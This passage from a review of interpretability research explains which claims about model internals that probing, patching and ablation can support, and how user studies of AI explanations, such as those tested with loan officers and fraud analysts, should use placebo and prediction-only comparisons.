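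They then used activation patching, running a model on a positive phrase and a negative one and replacing the value along the direction in one run with the value from the other. With the best of the five directions, this reversed the model's classification of 53.5% of phrases from real film reviews, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. In an ablation test, removing the direction eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, which would take a model that had always been right down to 62%. Removing it only at commas eliminated 36%, so the model was apparently using commas to store the sentiment of the preceding words.

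The best direction for reading sentiment may not be the best for changing it. In a smaller model, the probe's direction sorted words into positive and negative with 89% accuracy, better than the other four directions. But patching along it reversed only 16.8% of the verdicts on real phrases, compared with 53.5% for the direction found by a method trained to change the output.

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, found that the effect of removing a sentiment direction also depends heavily on the model. Radwan wrote about 50 short texts for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged the activations for each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. If v is that direction, with length 1, ablation replaces every activation h with

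h − (h · v)v,

which leaves nothing along v. Radwan did this at every layer and every position in the text.

| Model | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy without the direction | Average loss from removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% | 0.15 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 0.88 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 0.08 points |

With only two possible answers, Qwen3-8B did no better than chance. Llama kept most of its accuracy, so it must have had other information about sentiment. However, adding the direction to make a model's own writing more positive or negative worked in Llama and Mistral models but not in Qwen or Gemma models.

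Random directions are a weak control here. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually captures very little of any activation, so removing it hardly changes anything. A stricter control would remove a direction that captures as much of the activation as the tested direction but represents something else, such as the film's genre.

The third level is about what a model would have done on a particular input if its activations had been different, such as whether it would have called a review negative instead of positive. Researchers can rerun the same review with an altered activation, but this only shows the effect of that edit. "If the model had read the review as negative" could correspond to many edits, some confined to one layer and others spread across the network. Joshi and colleagues therefore think that a counterfactual claim needs a model of how the network's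 parts depend on each other, including what should stay fixed. In their view, most counterfactual claims about language models are intervention results stated too strongly.

They also put claims that a part is necessary, or is the only mechanism, at the third level. Patching can show that changing a part is enough to change the output, and ablation can show that removing it harms the model's performance. Neither rules out a second part that does the same job, or one that takes over when the first is missing. Researchers can partly address this by patching in both directions. For sentiment, they would put the activation from a positive review into the run on a negative one, and then the reverse.

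### Choosing the verb

Joshi and colleagues list wording that fits each level:

| Level | Typical methods | Verbs and phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Training a probe, recording which inputs activate a feature | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from", "activates on" |
| Intervention | Ablation, activation patching, adding a direction | "causally affects", "influences", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
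| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs that a mechanism is unique | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "the circuit" |

They also offer authors a checklist. Applied to Radwan's result for Llama, it might look like this:

1. What did we measure? The model's accuracy on film reviews with and without the direction.
2. What level of evidence does the method give? Intervention.
3. What level does the claim need? Intervention, if we write that removing the direction lowers accuracy. Counterfactual, if we write that the model computes sentiment with it.
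4. Does the method reach the level of the claim? It does for the first version. For the second, we need a stronger test or weaker wording.
5. Which alternatives remain? Other directions may also carry sentiment.
6. What did we vary to see whether the result was robust? The model and the random directions used for comparison.
7. Where does the result apply? To these models and to short film reviews.

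Radwan does state the main limit, which is that the ablation is not counterfactual evidence.

The checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association claim, but the table puts "encodes" at the top level, following the codebook for the team's audit of published papers. Many researchers use the word just to mean that a probe can read something. If an author followed the checklist and wrote "layer 12 encodes sentiment" after training a probe, the claim would have been two levels above its evidence in the audit. It is safer to write "a probe can read sentiment from layer 12".

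### How often is the wording too strong?

For the audit, Joshi and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, go through 50 papers from 2021 to 2026 about the insides of models. It picked out 186 claims and recorded the level of each claim's method and wording. One claim rested on conceptual analysis and got no score. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5%) had wording stronger than the method supported. In 76 cases the wording was one level too high, typically because the authors used patching but wrote about "the circuit". In 23 it was two levels too high, as when they used a probe and wrote "encodes". Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers.

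The 53.5% is less certain than it looks. The team had supervised and refined the model's first set of ratings, and when the same model rated the claims again from a fixed prompt, the rate fell to 41.9%. Across seven models given this prompt, including Opus, the rate ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' agreement was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording. Only the first met the threshold of 0.6 that the team had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the level of the wording for only 34.4% of the claims.

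Closer agreement among the models wouldn't have proved their ratings right, because they had all been trained on much the same literature. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction, and most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared.

The scoring was also strict. It treated "may encode" the same as "encodes", and it counted "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists, although authors may mean only the circuit they found. When the team reclassified 12 claims whose scores depended only on such conventions, the rate fell from 53.5% to 47.0%.

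Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the audit as evidence that the papers' findings are untrustworthy. One paper's claim to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm was stronger than the method supported, yet several groups have replicated the findings. The audit measures how a reader could misunderstand a claim by taking its verb literally. The papers weren't a random sample, and the models disagreed a lot, so the audit gives only a rough idea of how common the problem is.

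### Could a random network pass the same test?

A carefully worded claim still needs a test that isn't too easy to pass. For probes, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, recommends a control task in which researchers give words arbitrary labels and train the same kind of probe to predict them. If it succeeds, the probe is powerful enough to learn labels that have nothing to do with the model, so its success with a property like sentiment is weaker evidence about the model. The review also recommends using the simplest probe that works, repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits, and showing results for every layer instead of only the best one. It treats probing mainly as a way to find hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervention.

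Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, need a similar control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They also trained them on copies of these models with random parameters. For 100 features from each autoencoder, another language model wrote a description and then used it to pick out the words that activated the feature. (A later section covers this kind of automatic scoring.)

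For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smaller models, the trained version had a larger advantage. The team also ran a control that replaced each word's usual input with fresh noise each time the word appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance.

A random network turns each word into its own consistent pattern, so a feature can respond to "Tuesday" and be correctly described as "the word Tuesday" even though the network has learned nothing about days of the week. Heap and colleagues could separate trained from random networks by measuring how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract, while features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few words. This measure isn't enough by itself, because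 the spread was also wide in the noise control, where the features meant nothing.

Heap and colleagues argue that a good average score doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder's features reflect something the model has learned. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed either its feature directions or its pattern of feature activity at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Their scores were also close for probing (0.69 against 0.72) and for changing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, although they captured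 about 71% of the variation in the data.

The result for changing behaviour matters most because it means even an intervention test can be too easy to pass. Authors who report an intervention score for an autoencoder should also report the score of a partly random one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, adds that the evidence should suit each claim about a feature. For instance, to show that a feature responds to sarcasm, authors should test it on new sarcastic and sincere texts and check that it differs from similar features. To show that the features improve a classifier, they should compare it with another classifier given the same labelled examples.

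### A patch can work for the wrong reason

Activation patching can change the output through parts that the model wasn't using. The survey illustrates this problem with work by Makelov and colleagues.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b. The value of a is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but nothing later in the network uses it. Raising b would push the output towards "positive", but b is always 0 on real reviews. Neither number explains how the model recognises sentiment, which it does somewhere else.

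Suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal direction, in which a and b rise together. A positive review has the activation (1, 0) and a negative one has (−1, 0). Giving the negative review the positive review's value along the diagonal means adding (1, 1), which changes its activation to (0, 1). Because b is now 1 instead of 0, the output moves towards "positive". The researcher seems to have found the sentiment direction, but the patch has only combined a, which doesn't affect the output, with b, which normally never changes.

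The claim "the model uses this direction to recognise sentiment" is false, even though patching along the direction changes the output, because the claim is about the unmodified model. The researcher could discover the mistake by patching a and b separately. Changing a alone would not affect the output, and b has the same value in both reviews, so patching b would leave it unchanged.

### Would another analyst find the same circuit?

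Some papers describe a whole circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a task. Analysts looking for a circuit must choose, for example, how to disable a component and how to measure the effect. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how much those choices affect the conclusion.

The test used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and a well-studied task. Given a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed a cup to", the model should continue with "Anna". Mahale combined options for seven choices, taken from published software, in 15,840 ways and searched for a circuit with each combination. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which region of the network was responsible and whether the circuit was large or small.

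Two randomly chosen analyses produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that a large circuit mainly in the early layers did the task. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that a small circuit mainly in the late layers did it.

Some of this disagreement was only about size, so Mahale also left size out of the statement and compared circuits with the same number of connections:

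| What Mahale compared | Pairs that disagreed |
|---|---|
| Region and size, all analyses | 73.2% |
| Region and size, analyses that measured damage in the same way | 59.4% |
| Region only, all analyses | 57.3% |
| Region only, circuits with the same number of connections | 27.1% |
| Region only, random circuits with the same number of connections | 38.2% |

The searches therefore did only slightly better than chance. The 27.1% is an average across circuit sizes. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same statement, but at the smaller sizes, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed.

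The typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections, and the circuits' agreement on which sentences they got right was barely above chance (0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect). If they were different descriptions of the same mechanism, they should have succeeded and failed on the same sentences.

The study covers one small model and one task. More than half of the analyses produced no circuit, and more than half of the rest used the same measure of damage, so the exact figures depend on the mix of analyses. Still, when a paper reports one circuit from one analysis, readers cannot tell whether equally reasonable settings would have produced a different circuit.

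Mahale wants companies to follow a rule before they put such claims in the technical documents that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems: list the defensible analyses, run them, and report what percentage support the most common statement. Even the most lenient version of the rule requires 80%, and this example reached 41.1%. Researchers could report the same figure in their papers. If they can't run thousands of analyses, they should at least vary the measure of damage, which affected the statement more than any of the other six choices.

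### Does the part do the same job elsewhere?

Even if researchers agree on which part matters, they can be wrong about its job. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quirke asked four questions about them:

1. Does removing the head damage the model's performance on one kind of task more than on others?
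2. Can a probe read the task from the head's activations?
3. After the head has been removed, does restoring its activation on the same prompt repair the damage?
4. Does moving its activation to a different prompt make the model carry out the first prompt's computation?

Quirke calls a head that passes the first test "necessary", a weaker sense of the word than Joshi and colleagues use. Authors often assign a component a role after the first three tests, but a head that carries an instruction such as "add" should also pass the fourth.

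In one case, removing five selected attention heads from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the right answer to sums with clock times about 6.5 times less likely, but made right answers on other kinds of task at most 1.6 times less likely. A probe could identify the task from the heads' activations. Restoring the leading head's activation while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the damage caused by removing that head. These results could easily have led to the conclusion that this head makes the model add or subtract.

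Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt, and the answer to the addition prompt became about 3.4 times as likely. But when the activation came from another subtraction prompt, the answer to that source prompt became 3.8 times as likely. The head was carrying over something general about the source prompt rather than the instruction to add. Without the second comparison, Quirke could have wrongly reported that addition had been transferred.

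None of the heads that Quirke put through the transfer test passed it cleanly, though the test was run with all its controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The failures don't prove that these models lack a transferable instruction, because the test may miss some kinds. In one check, adding an internal state known to carry a task raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't specify a task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified a different one. Other components, or several heads together, might carry the instruction instead.

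These results are consistent with a claim such as "this head helps the model process prompts about clock times", but claiming that "this head selects addition" would require a successful transfer.

### What would prove the claim wrong?

The transfer test was informative because the head could fail it. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that every claim about a model's internals should be falsifiable (some result could refute it), reproducible (it holds across repeated runs and new kinds of input) and predictive (it can be used to predict what will happen in cases nobody has tried).

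One example is a system that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as "el doctor", the masculine form, although the English sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender. Researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine form. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might therefore detect doctors, which would mean that the system is biased, or it might detect men, which would not. Testing more sentences like those in the training data can't settle this. The researchers need a sentence to which a doctor detector and a man detector would respond differently, such as one about a doctor who is clearly a woman. If the neuron stays inactive, it doesn't simply detect doctors.

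Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards, and none fully meets all three. Probing does best on reproducibility, and attention weights meet none of them. The ratings are their judgement, and an individual study can do better than its family, for example if the researchers write down what their explanation predicts for new inputs and then test it. The CHIVE experiments did something similar when they tested whether interpretability tools helped to predict the effects of edits.

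### Is it enough that the method works?

Some researchers think much of this is unnecessary. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that the field should choose measurable tasks that advance its real goals, such as safer models, and judge methods by their performance on those tasks. Some methods have worked without anyone showing that they had found a unique mechanism. Joshi and colleagues themselves mention that concepts extracted from a chess program improved grandmasters' play, and that certain directions in a language model make it refuse requests.

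They reply that such successes may not last when conditions change. Edits to a model's knowledge can stop working when somebody rephrases the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of text. Researchers who know which assumptions a method depends on can check them before using it somewhere new, rather than risk discovering a problem only when the method fails.

This is a good reason not to generalise from one success, but not every purpose requires a unique mechanism. A company that uses a probe to detect harmful requests needs to know how many the probe catches and how many harmless ones it flags. The company can measure both by testing the probe on realistic requests, including new kinds, and can repeat the test when its users' behaviour changes. Joshi and colleagues accept that different uses need different guarantees. A yes-or-no classifier only requires knowing the internal variables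 up to transformations that leave the two classes separable, whereas editing a single fact requires identifying the individual variable.

A paper that relies on the practical argument must keep its claims practical. Joshi and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on probes for monitoring Google's Gemini models as an example of good wording. The paper reports where the probes worked and where they failed to generalise, and does not say what Gemini "represents" or "computes".

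## What should a user study measure, and against what comparison?

A user study should measure the ability that researchers claim people have, and compare people who see the explanations with people who see everything else. To show that the content of the explanations matters, researchers also need a group that sees placebo explanations, which look like real ones but contain no useful information about the model. Researchers often just ask people whether they liked the explanations, and some compare people who have a model and its explanations with people who have neither.

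### What each outcome can show

Suppose a bank's model recommends approving or refusing loans, and a paper presents a method for explaining its recommendations to loan officers. The researchers could measure six outcomes, each of which supports a different claim:

| Outcome | What the officers do | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate how much they liked the explanations | Officers like the explanations |
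| Self-rated understanding | Rate how well they understand the model | Officers feel that they understand it |
| Forward simulation | Predict the recommendation for a new application | Officers can predict the model on applications like these |
| Counterfactual simulation | Say whether a higher income would change the recommendation | Officers know how the model responds to changes like this |
| Finding errors | Pick out wrong recommendations, or the worse of two models | Officers can spot failures of this kind |
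| Quality of decisions | Decide which loans to approve | The explanations improve these decisions |

Satisfaction and self-rated understanding are easy to measure with a questionnaire, but people can feel that they understand a model when they don't. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which participants overestimated how well they understood a model after reading explanations of single decisions. They rated their understanding lower after taking a test on how the model worked.

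Forward simulation checks understanding directly, but people can predict a model well for the wrong reason. If applicants with high incomes usually own their homes, an officer who wrongly believes that the model uses home ownership rather than income will still predict most of its recommendations. Counterfactual simulation would expose the mistake, because this officer would expect the recommendation to stay the same if the researchers lowered an applicant's income and changed nothing else.

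People who can predict a model don't necessarily make better decisions with it. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment experiments, for example, people were best at predicting the small model whose workings they could see, but they did not use it any better. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, cite a similar result by Buçinca and colleagues. They also point out that people rarely have to guess a model's output in real work, where a loan officer, for instance, can read the recommendation.

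Studies that measure decisions should report results separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong, because a gain in one group can cancel out a loss in the other. Suppose the model is right about 80 applications out of 100. With explanations, officers accept 90% of its correct recommendations instead of 80%, which adds eight good decisions. They also accept 80% of its wrong recommendations instead of 40%, which removes eight. Overall accuracy doesn't change, although the officers have become much worse at catching the model's mistakes.

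Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced a classifier. Heatmaps sometimes helped, but many studies found no effect or even harm. The heatmaps usually helped participants judge the AI (for instance, by predicting its output) only when the AI was wrong, and usually helped them classify the image themselves only when the AI was right.

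### How a forward-simulation study works

To test whether explanations help loan officers predict the bank's model, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the test cases in advance, from applications that played no part in training the model. Include equal numbers of approvals and refusals, and some cases where the model is wrong.
2. Randomly assign officers to a group with explanations or a group without them.
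3. Ask everyone to predict the model's output for a few applications, to find out how well they do before they know anything about the model.
4. Run the training trials. Officers see, say, 20 applications with the model's recommendations, and one group also sees an explanation of each recommendation.
5. Run the test trials on new applications, withholding both the recommendations and the explanations. Officers predict what the model would recommend.
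6. Count a prediction as correct if it matches the model, even when the model is wrong, and compare the two groups.

When two outputs are equally common, guessing gives a score of 50%. If the model approved 80% of the test applications, an officer who always predicted "approve" would score 80%, so a score of 75% would be poor. Papers should report the score from always giving the most common answer.

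The study fails if the explanations reveal the answer. An officer who sees three long bars in favour of refusal and one short bar in favour of approval can guess the recommendation without understanding anything about the model. With SHAP, the officer could calculate the output, because the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one. Similarly, Davoodi and colleagues' participants could predict an image classifier's output without looking at the birds. Withholding the explanations in the test trials prevents this and ensures that the test measures what people have learned about the model in general.

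The study can also fail because people don't need the model to do the task. Suppose participants can tell the right answer for 90% of the cases, the model is right for 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. With two possible answers, a participant who has never heard of the model and just gives their own answer will match it

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%

of the time. A paper could report this 86% as evidence that people understand the model, although it only shows that both are good at the task. If the model is wrong in half of the test cases, the same participant matches it only

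0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 50%

of the time, which is no better than guessing. Such a test set contains far more errors than the model normally makes, so authors should also report the scores for each half.

### Four comparisons

Comparing people who see a model's predictions and explanations with people who work without the model measures the value of the whole system, but cannot show that the explanations contributed anything. Amarasinghe and colleagues make this criticism of a study in which five anaesthetists tried to detect the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. The anaesthetists did better with a model and its SHAP explanations than with neither, but the predictions alone may have caused the improvement. Müller cites a review by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that people with explained predictions did better than people without AI, but no better than people who saw only the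 predictions.

A claim about explanations needs a comparison group that sees the predictions without the explanations. Everything else should be the same for both groups, including the layout, time allowed, instructions and pay.

A third group of officers can use a simpler method, such as seeing the model's confidence in its recommendation or a list of the most unusual facts in the application. If they do as well as the officers who see the new explanations, the study may still show that those explanations help, but it gives no reason to prefer them to the simpler method.

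The fourth comparison is with a placebo explanation. Having something to read may make people slow down, think harder or trust the system more, whatever the text contains. A good placebo has the same length, format and position on the screen as the real explanation.

Researchers have used several kinds of placebo. Some restate what people already know, such as "the model considers this the best option". Others give random importance scores or list obviously irrelevant facts. People can easily ignore an irrelevant list, so beating it doesn't show much. Random scores can actively mislead people, so a real explanation may beat them only because the scores did harm. For this or similar reasons, Shymanski and colleagues think random or false explanations are generally unsuitable as a baseline, and prefer restatements. If researchers do use random scores, they also need the prediction-only group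 to see whether the real explanations helped or the random ones hurt.

### A placebo experiment with Airbnb prices

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick the better of two models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, and the Los Angeles model did worse.

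Each participant made ten comparisons. In each, they saw a listing, both models' predictions and errors for it, and, for each model, a bar chart of its most important features. They then predicted which model would be more accurate on new listings. The instructions warned that the model with the smaller error on the listing shown would not always be the better one.

The researchers randomly varied where the importance scores came from. Some participants saw the weights of a linear model fitted by one of two methods, ridge or lasso. Others saw SHAP scores for a more complex model, and the placebo group saw random numbers. The models used either 19 features of each listing or 27. These are the percentages of correct choices:

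| Importance scores | 19 features | 27 features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Random (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |

The percentages of right answers in the 27-feature column look weaker when compared with the placebo, which used random numbers, than with chance. SHAP's 69.5% is almost 20 points above chance but only nine above the placebo. Lasso's 54.3% is slightly above chance but below the placebo, and ridge did worse than both.

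Dinu and colleagues suspect that people in the placebo group ignored the charts and chose the model with the smaller displayed error. That strategy would have been right in six of the ten comparisons with 27 features and five of the ten with 19, which fits the results closely. They didn't include a group that saw only the predictions and errors, so they couldn't confirm their suspicion.

The groups' tasks may also have differed in difficulty, because each explanation method had its own pair of models. With 27 features, the two models in the SHAP group differed in accuracy by 0.36 on the test listings, compared with about 0.14 for ridge and 0.15 for lasso. SHAP's advantage may therefore be partly due to this larger gap. With 19 features, the two ridge models differed by less than 0.01, so neither was much better than the other.

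Dinu and colleagues conclude that the explanations were of marginal use in this task and sometimes led to worse decisions. That seems right for these novice participants, but the experiment is a poor guide to which method is best because the pairs of models were unequal. It does show why 50% would have been the wrong comparison.

### What satisfaction ratings missed

Shymanski and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether ratings can distinguish useful explanations from placebos. In the larger one, 189 people chose the ages at which hypothetical Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments but for fewer years, so the best age depends partly on how long the person will live. An online calculator supplied the right answers.

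Participants in three equal groups practised on ten cases and saw the best filing ages after each. One group got no explanation. The placebo group read sentences such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." For the same case, the third group read that the person had a long lifespan and should therefore file later to increase the monthly payments. Shymanski and colleagues call this kind of explanation actionable because people can apply it to new cases. All three groups then took a test of ten new cases without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

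| Group | Average error in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.23 years | 2.87 years |
| Placebo | 3.36 years | 3.05 years |
| Actionable explanation | 2.95 years | 2.52 years |

People with actionable explanations made clearly smaller errors in the test than people with placebos (p = 0.0025, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect). Their advantage over people with no explanation was less certain (p = 0.073). According to the paper's abstract, they outperformed both groups on objective measures, but they clearly did so only on the bonus. The bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error, so errors of four years or more all earned nothing, however much they differed.

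Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with several statements on a seven-point scale. Average satisfaction with the AI agent that gave the explanations differed by less than half a point between the placebo and actionable groups, according to an equivalence test, which looks for evidence that two averages are close. The result was only just significant (p = 0.048). For the other two ratings, satisfaction with the practice section and how helpful the explanations seemed, the researchers could show neither a difference nor equivalence between these groups.

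People who made smaller errors did tend to be more satisfied with the practice section and to find the explanations more helpful, whichever explanations they had read. This may be because they gave these ratings after seeing their errors and earnings on the test. Researchers who reported only such ratings could easily mistake people's pleasure at doing well for evidence of a good explanation.

The same team's other experiment, described in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), used chess puzzles. During practice, an AI agent recommended moves. The placebo group read explanations like "This move is the most advantageous", while the actionable group read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" for the same move. In the test, participants looked for the best moves alone, and the researchers scored them higher for using fewer moves and less time. The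 average scores were 0.129 with actionable explanations, 0.102 with placebos and 0.110 with none. Only the difference between actionable explanations and placebos was statistically significant.

None of the three ratings differed significantly between the groups. Shymanski and colleagues take this to mean that people were equally satisfied, but with only about 30 people answering in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. They also discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. This could have distorted the comparison if one kind of explanation made people more likely to give up or guess. The screen also blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which the team suggests may have annoyed people. The group without explanations did not see this blurring.

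The Social Security experiment is therefore the better evidence. In it, one common rating failed to distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. In both experiments, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, and the test measured how well people had learned the task. The results are a reason to distrust satisfaction ratings, but they don't show whether SHAP or any other explanation method works.

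### How much could an explanation have helped?

If explanations don't improve people's decisions in an experiment, the explanations may be bad, or there may have been little left to improve. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes three quantities that help tell these cases apart. Using these quantities requires researchers to specify the decision, the facts that determine whether it was right, and a score for each result.

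Suppose loan officers decide on 100 applications, 60 of them from people who would repay, and score one point for each correct decision:

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Someone who approves every application | 60 |
| Loan officers who see the applications and the model's recommendations | 75 |
| Loan officers who also see explanations | 78 |
| An ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of everything in the applications | 85 |

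Using the information in each application, instead of following the best fixed rule, can gain anyone at most 85 − 60 = 25 points. This maximum depends on the task, not the explanation.

The gain beyond what people already know is 85 − 75 = 10 points. Strictly, the baseline should be the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees only the officers' decisions. This person could sometimes beat the officers, for instance by correcting a known habit of refusing too many people, but in this example they can do no better than copy the officers, so the baseline is 75.

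The researchers would randomly assign officers to see explanations or not, and would estimate the effect of the explanations as 78 − 75 = 3 points, out of the ten available. A better display or some training might help officers gain some of the other seven. But if officers had already scored 84 without explanations, only one point would have been available, and researchers could have learned little about the explanations from an experiment that found no effect.

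In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the framework, Hullman recommends that researchers first estimate the best attainable gain from existing data and look for another task if that gain is small. They can then collect people's decisions without explanations before running the full experiment.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from a loan application and the model's recommendation can't help an ideal decision-maker, who already knows how these relate to repayment. They conclude that anyone who offers such an explanation is assuming that people don't make perfect use of the information they have. This is a safe assumption, but a paper that relies on it should say what people are missing and how the explanation would help them see it.

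The team applied the framework to two older experiments. In one, people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews. Without explanations, they had achieved only about a fifth of the attainable gain, so they had plenty of room to improve. Heatmaps of the important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heatmaps of randomly chosen words raised it by 7. Given the margins of error, the three-point difference could be due to chance. Without the random heatmaps as a placebo, the whole 10-point gain would have looked like the effect of explaining the model.

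In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and their measured effects ranged from −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted this failure, but they did the calculation after they knew the results.

The framework is difficult to apply to images and long texts because researchers have to estimate how well an ideal decision-maker could do, and a flexible method can memorise the examples. People may also know things that are not in the data, such as what an applicant said in an interview. The team partly allows for this by treating people's decisions as an extra source of information.

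A more basic problem is that the score may omit something important. A reader of Hullman's post imagines a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender makes the applicant's job less secure. The officer might then approve the loan, which would count as a worse decision if the score rewards only repayment. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers misdescribe the decision.

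### Fraud detection and reviewer matching

Two studies from 2022 and 2023 measured decisions instead of opinions and found that popular explanation methods did not help. Valerie Chen and Ameet Talwalkar of Carnegie Mellon University worked on both.

Amarasinghe and colleagues studied three professional fraud analysts who reviewed orders for an online shop. A model gave each order a risk score, and the analysts could approve it, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. The researchers tested seven displays with 500 orders each. Two of the displays were placebos, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

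The main measure was the percentage of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions. The researchers set the costs after talking to the analysts. Missing a fraudulent $100 order cost $300, because of the lost goods, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Wrongly blocking a genuine $100 order cost $80. The researchers also measured the average time per decision, and added ten minutes for every order that went to a senior analyst.

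| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Time per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79.2 seconds | 76.6% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51.3 seconds | 82.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 seconds | 81.9% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 seconds | 80.9% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 seconds | 83.2% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 seconds | 82.7% |
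| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 seconds | 81.2% |

The score made the analysts faster. None of the explanations significantly reduced the losses, and taken together they slowed the analysts down. The real explanations did no better than the placebos.

The analysts thought otherwise, saying they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with real explanations. They rated the placebos low, so ratings did distinguish real explanations from empty ones here, unlike in the Social Security experiment. But the analysts performed about the same with both. Ratings can therefore miss a difference that matters for the task or show one that doesn't.

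An earlier experiment with the same shop and analysts came to a more favourable conclusion. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues reported that the score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and that explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. They used equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine orders, although only about 15% of the orders that analysts review are fraudulent. They also counted all errors equally and did not let the analysts pass orders on. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three of these conditions at once, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

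The researchers' own design also has a weakness, because the analysts saw the displays in a fixed sequence, starting with the order details alone and ending with the placebos. The analysts may have become faster with practice or, as the researchers suggest, better at ignoring explanations. Either effect could have made the placebos look better than they were.

The second study, *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023), was meant to help people who choose expert reviewers for scientific papers. These people often have a similarity score for each candidate but little else. The study's 271 participants did a simpler task that lay people could do, matching a short summary to one of three news articles. Everyone saw a similarity score for each article, and four of the five groups also saw highlighted text.

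On the 12 hard questions, the three articles were about similar events, and the article with the highest score was the right one only a third of the time. These were the participants' results:

| Highlights | Correct on hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| Words that affected the score, according to SHAP | 35.2% |
| Key sentences chosen by BERTSum, a summarising program | 36.7% |
| Sentences closest in meaning to the summary | 58.6% |

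The fifth group saw sentences that shared words with the summary and also did better than the group without highlights. Most people in every group with highlights said the highlights were helpful, including those who had done worse because of them.

The SHAP result is not very surprising, because SHAP explains the model's score, which was no better than a random choice on these questions. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a useless score can draw attention to the wrong words. The successful highlights pointed people to the passages they needed to compare without explaining the model, which is why a simpler method is a useful baseline.

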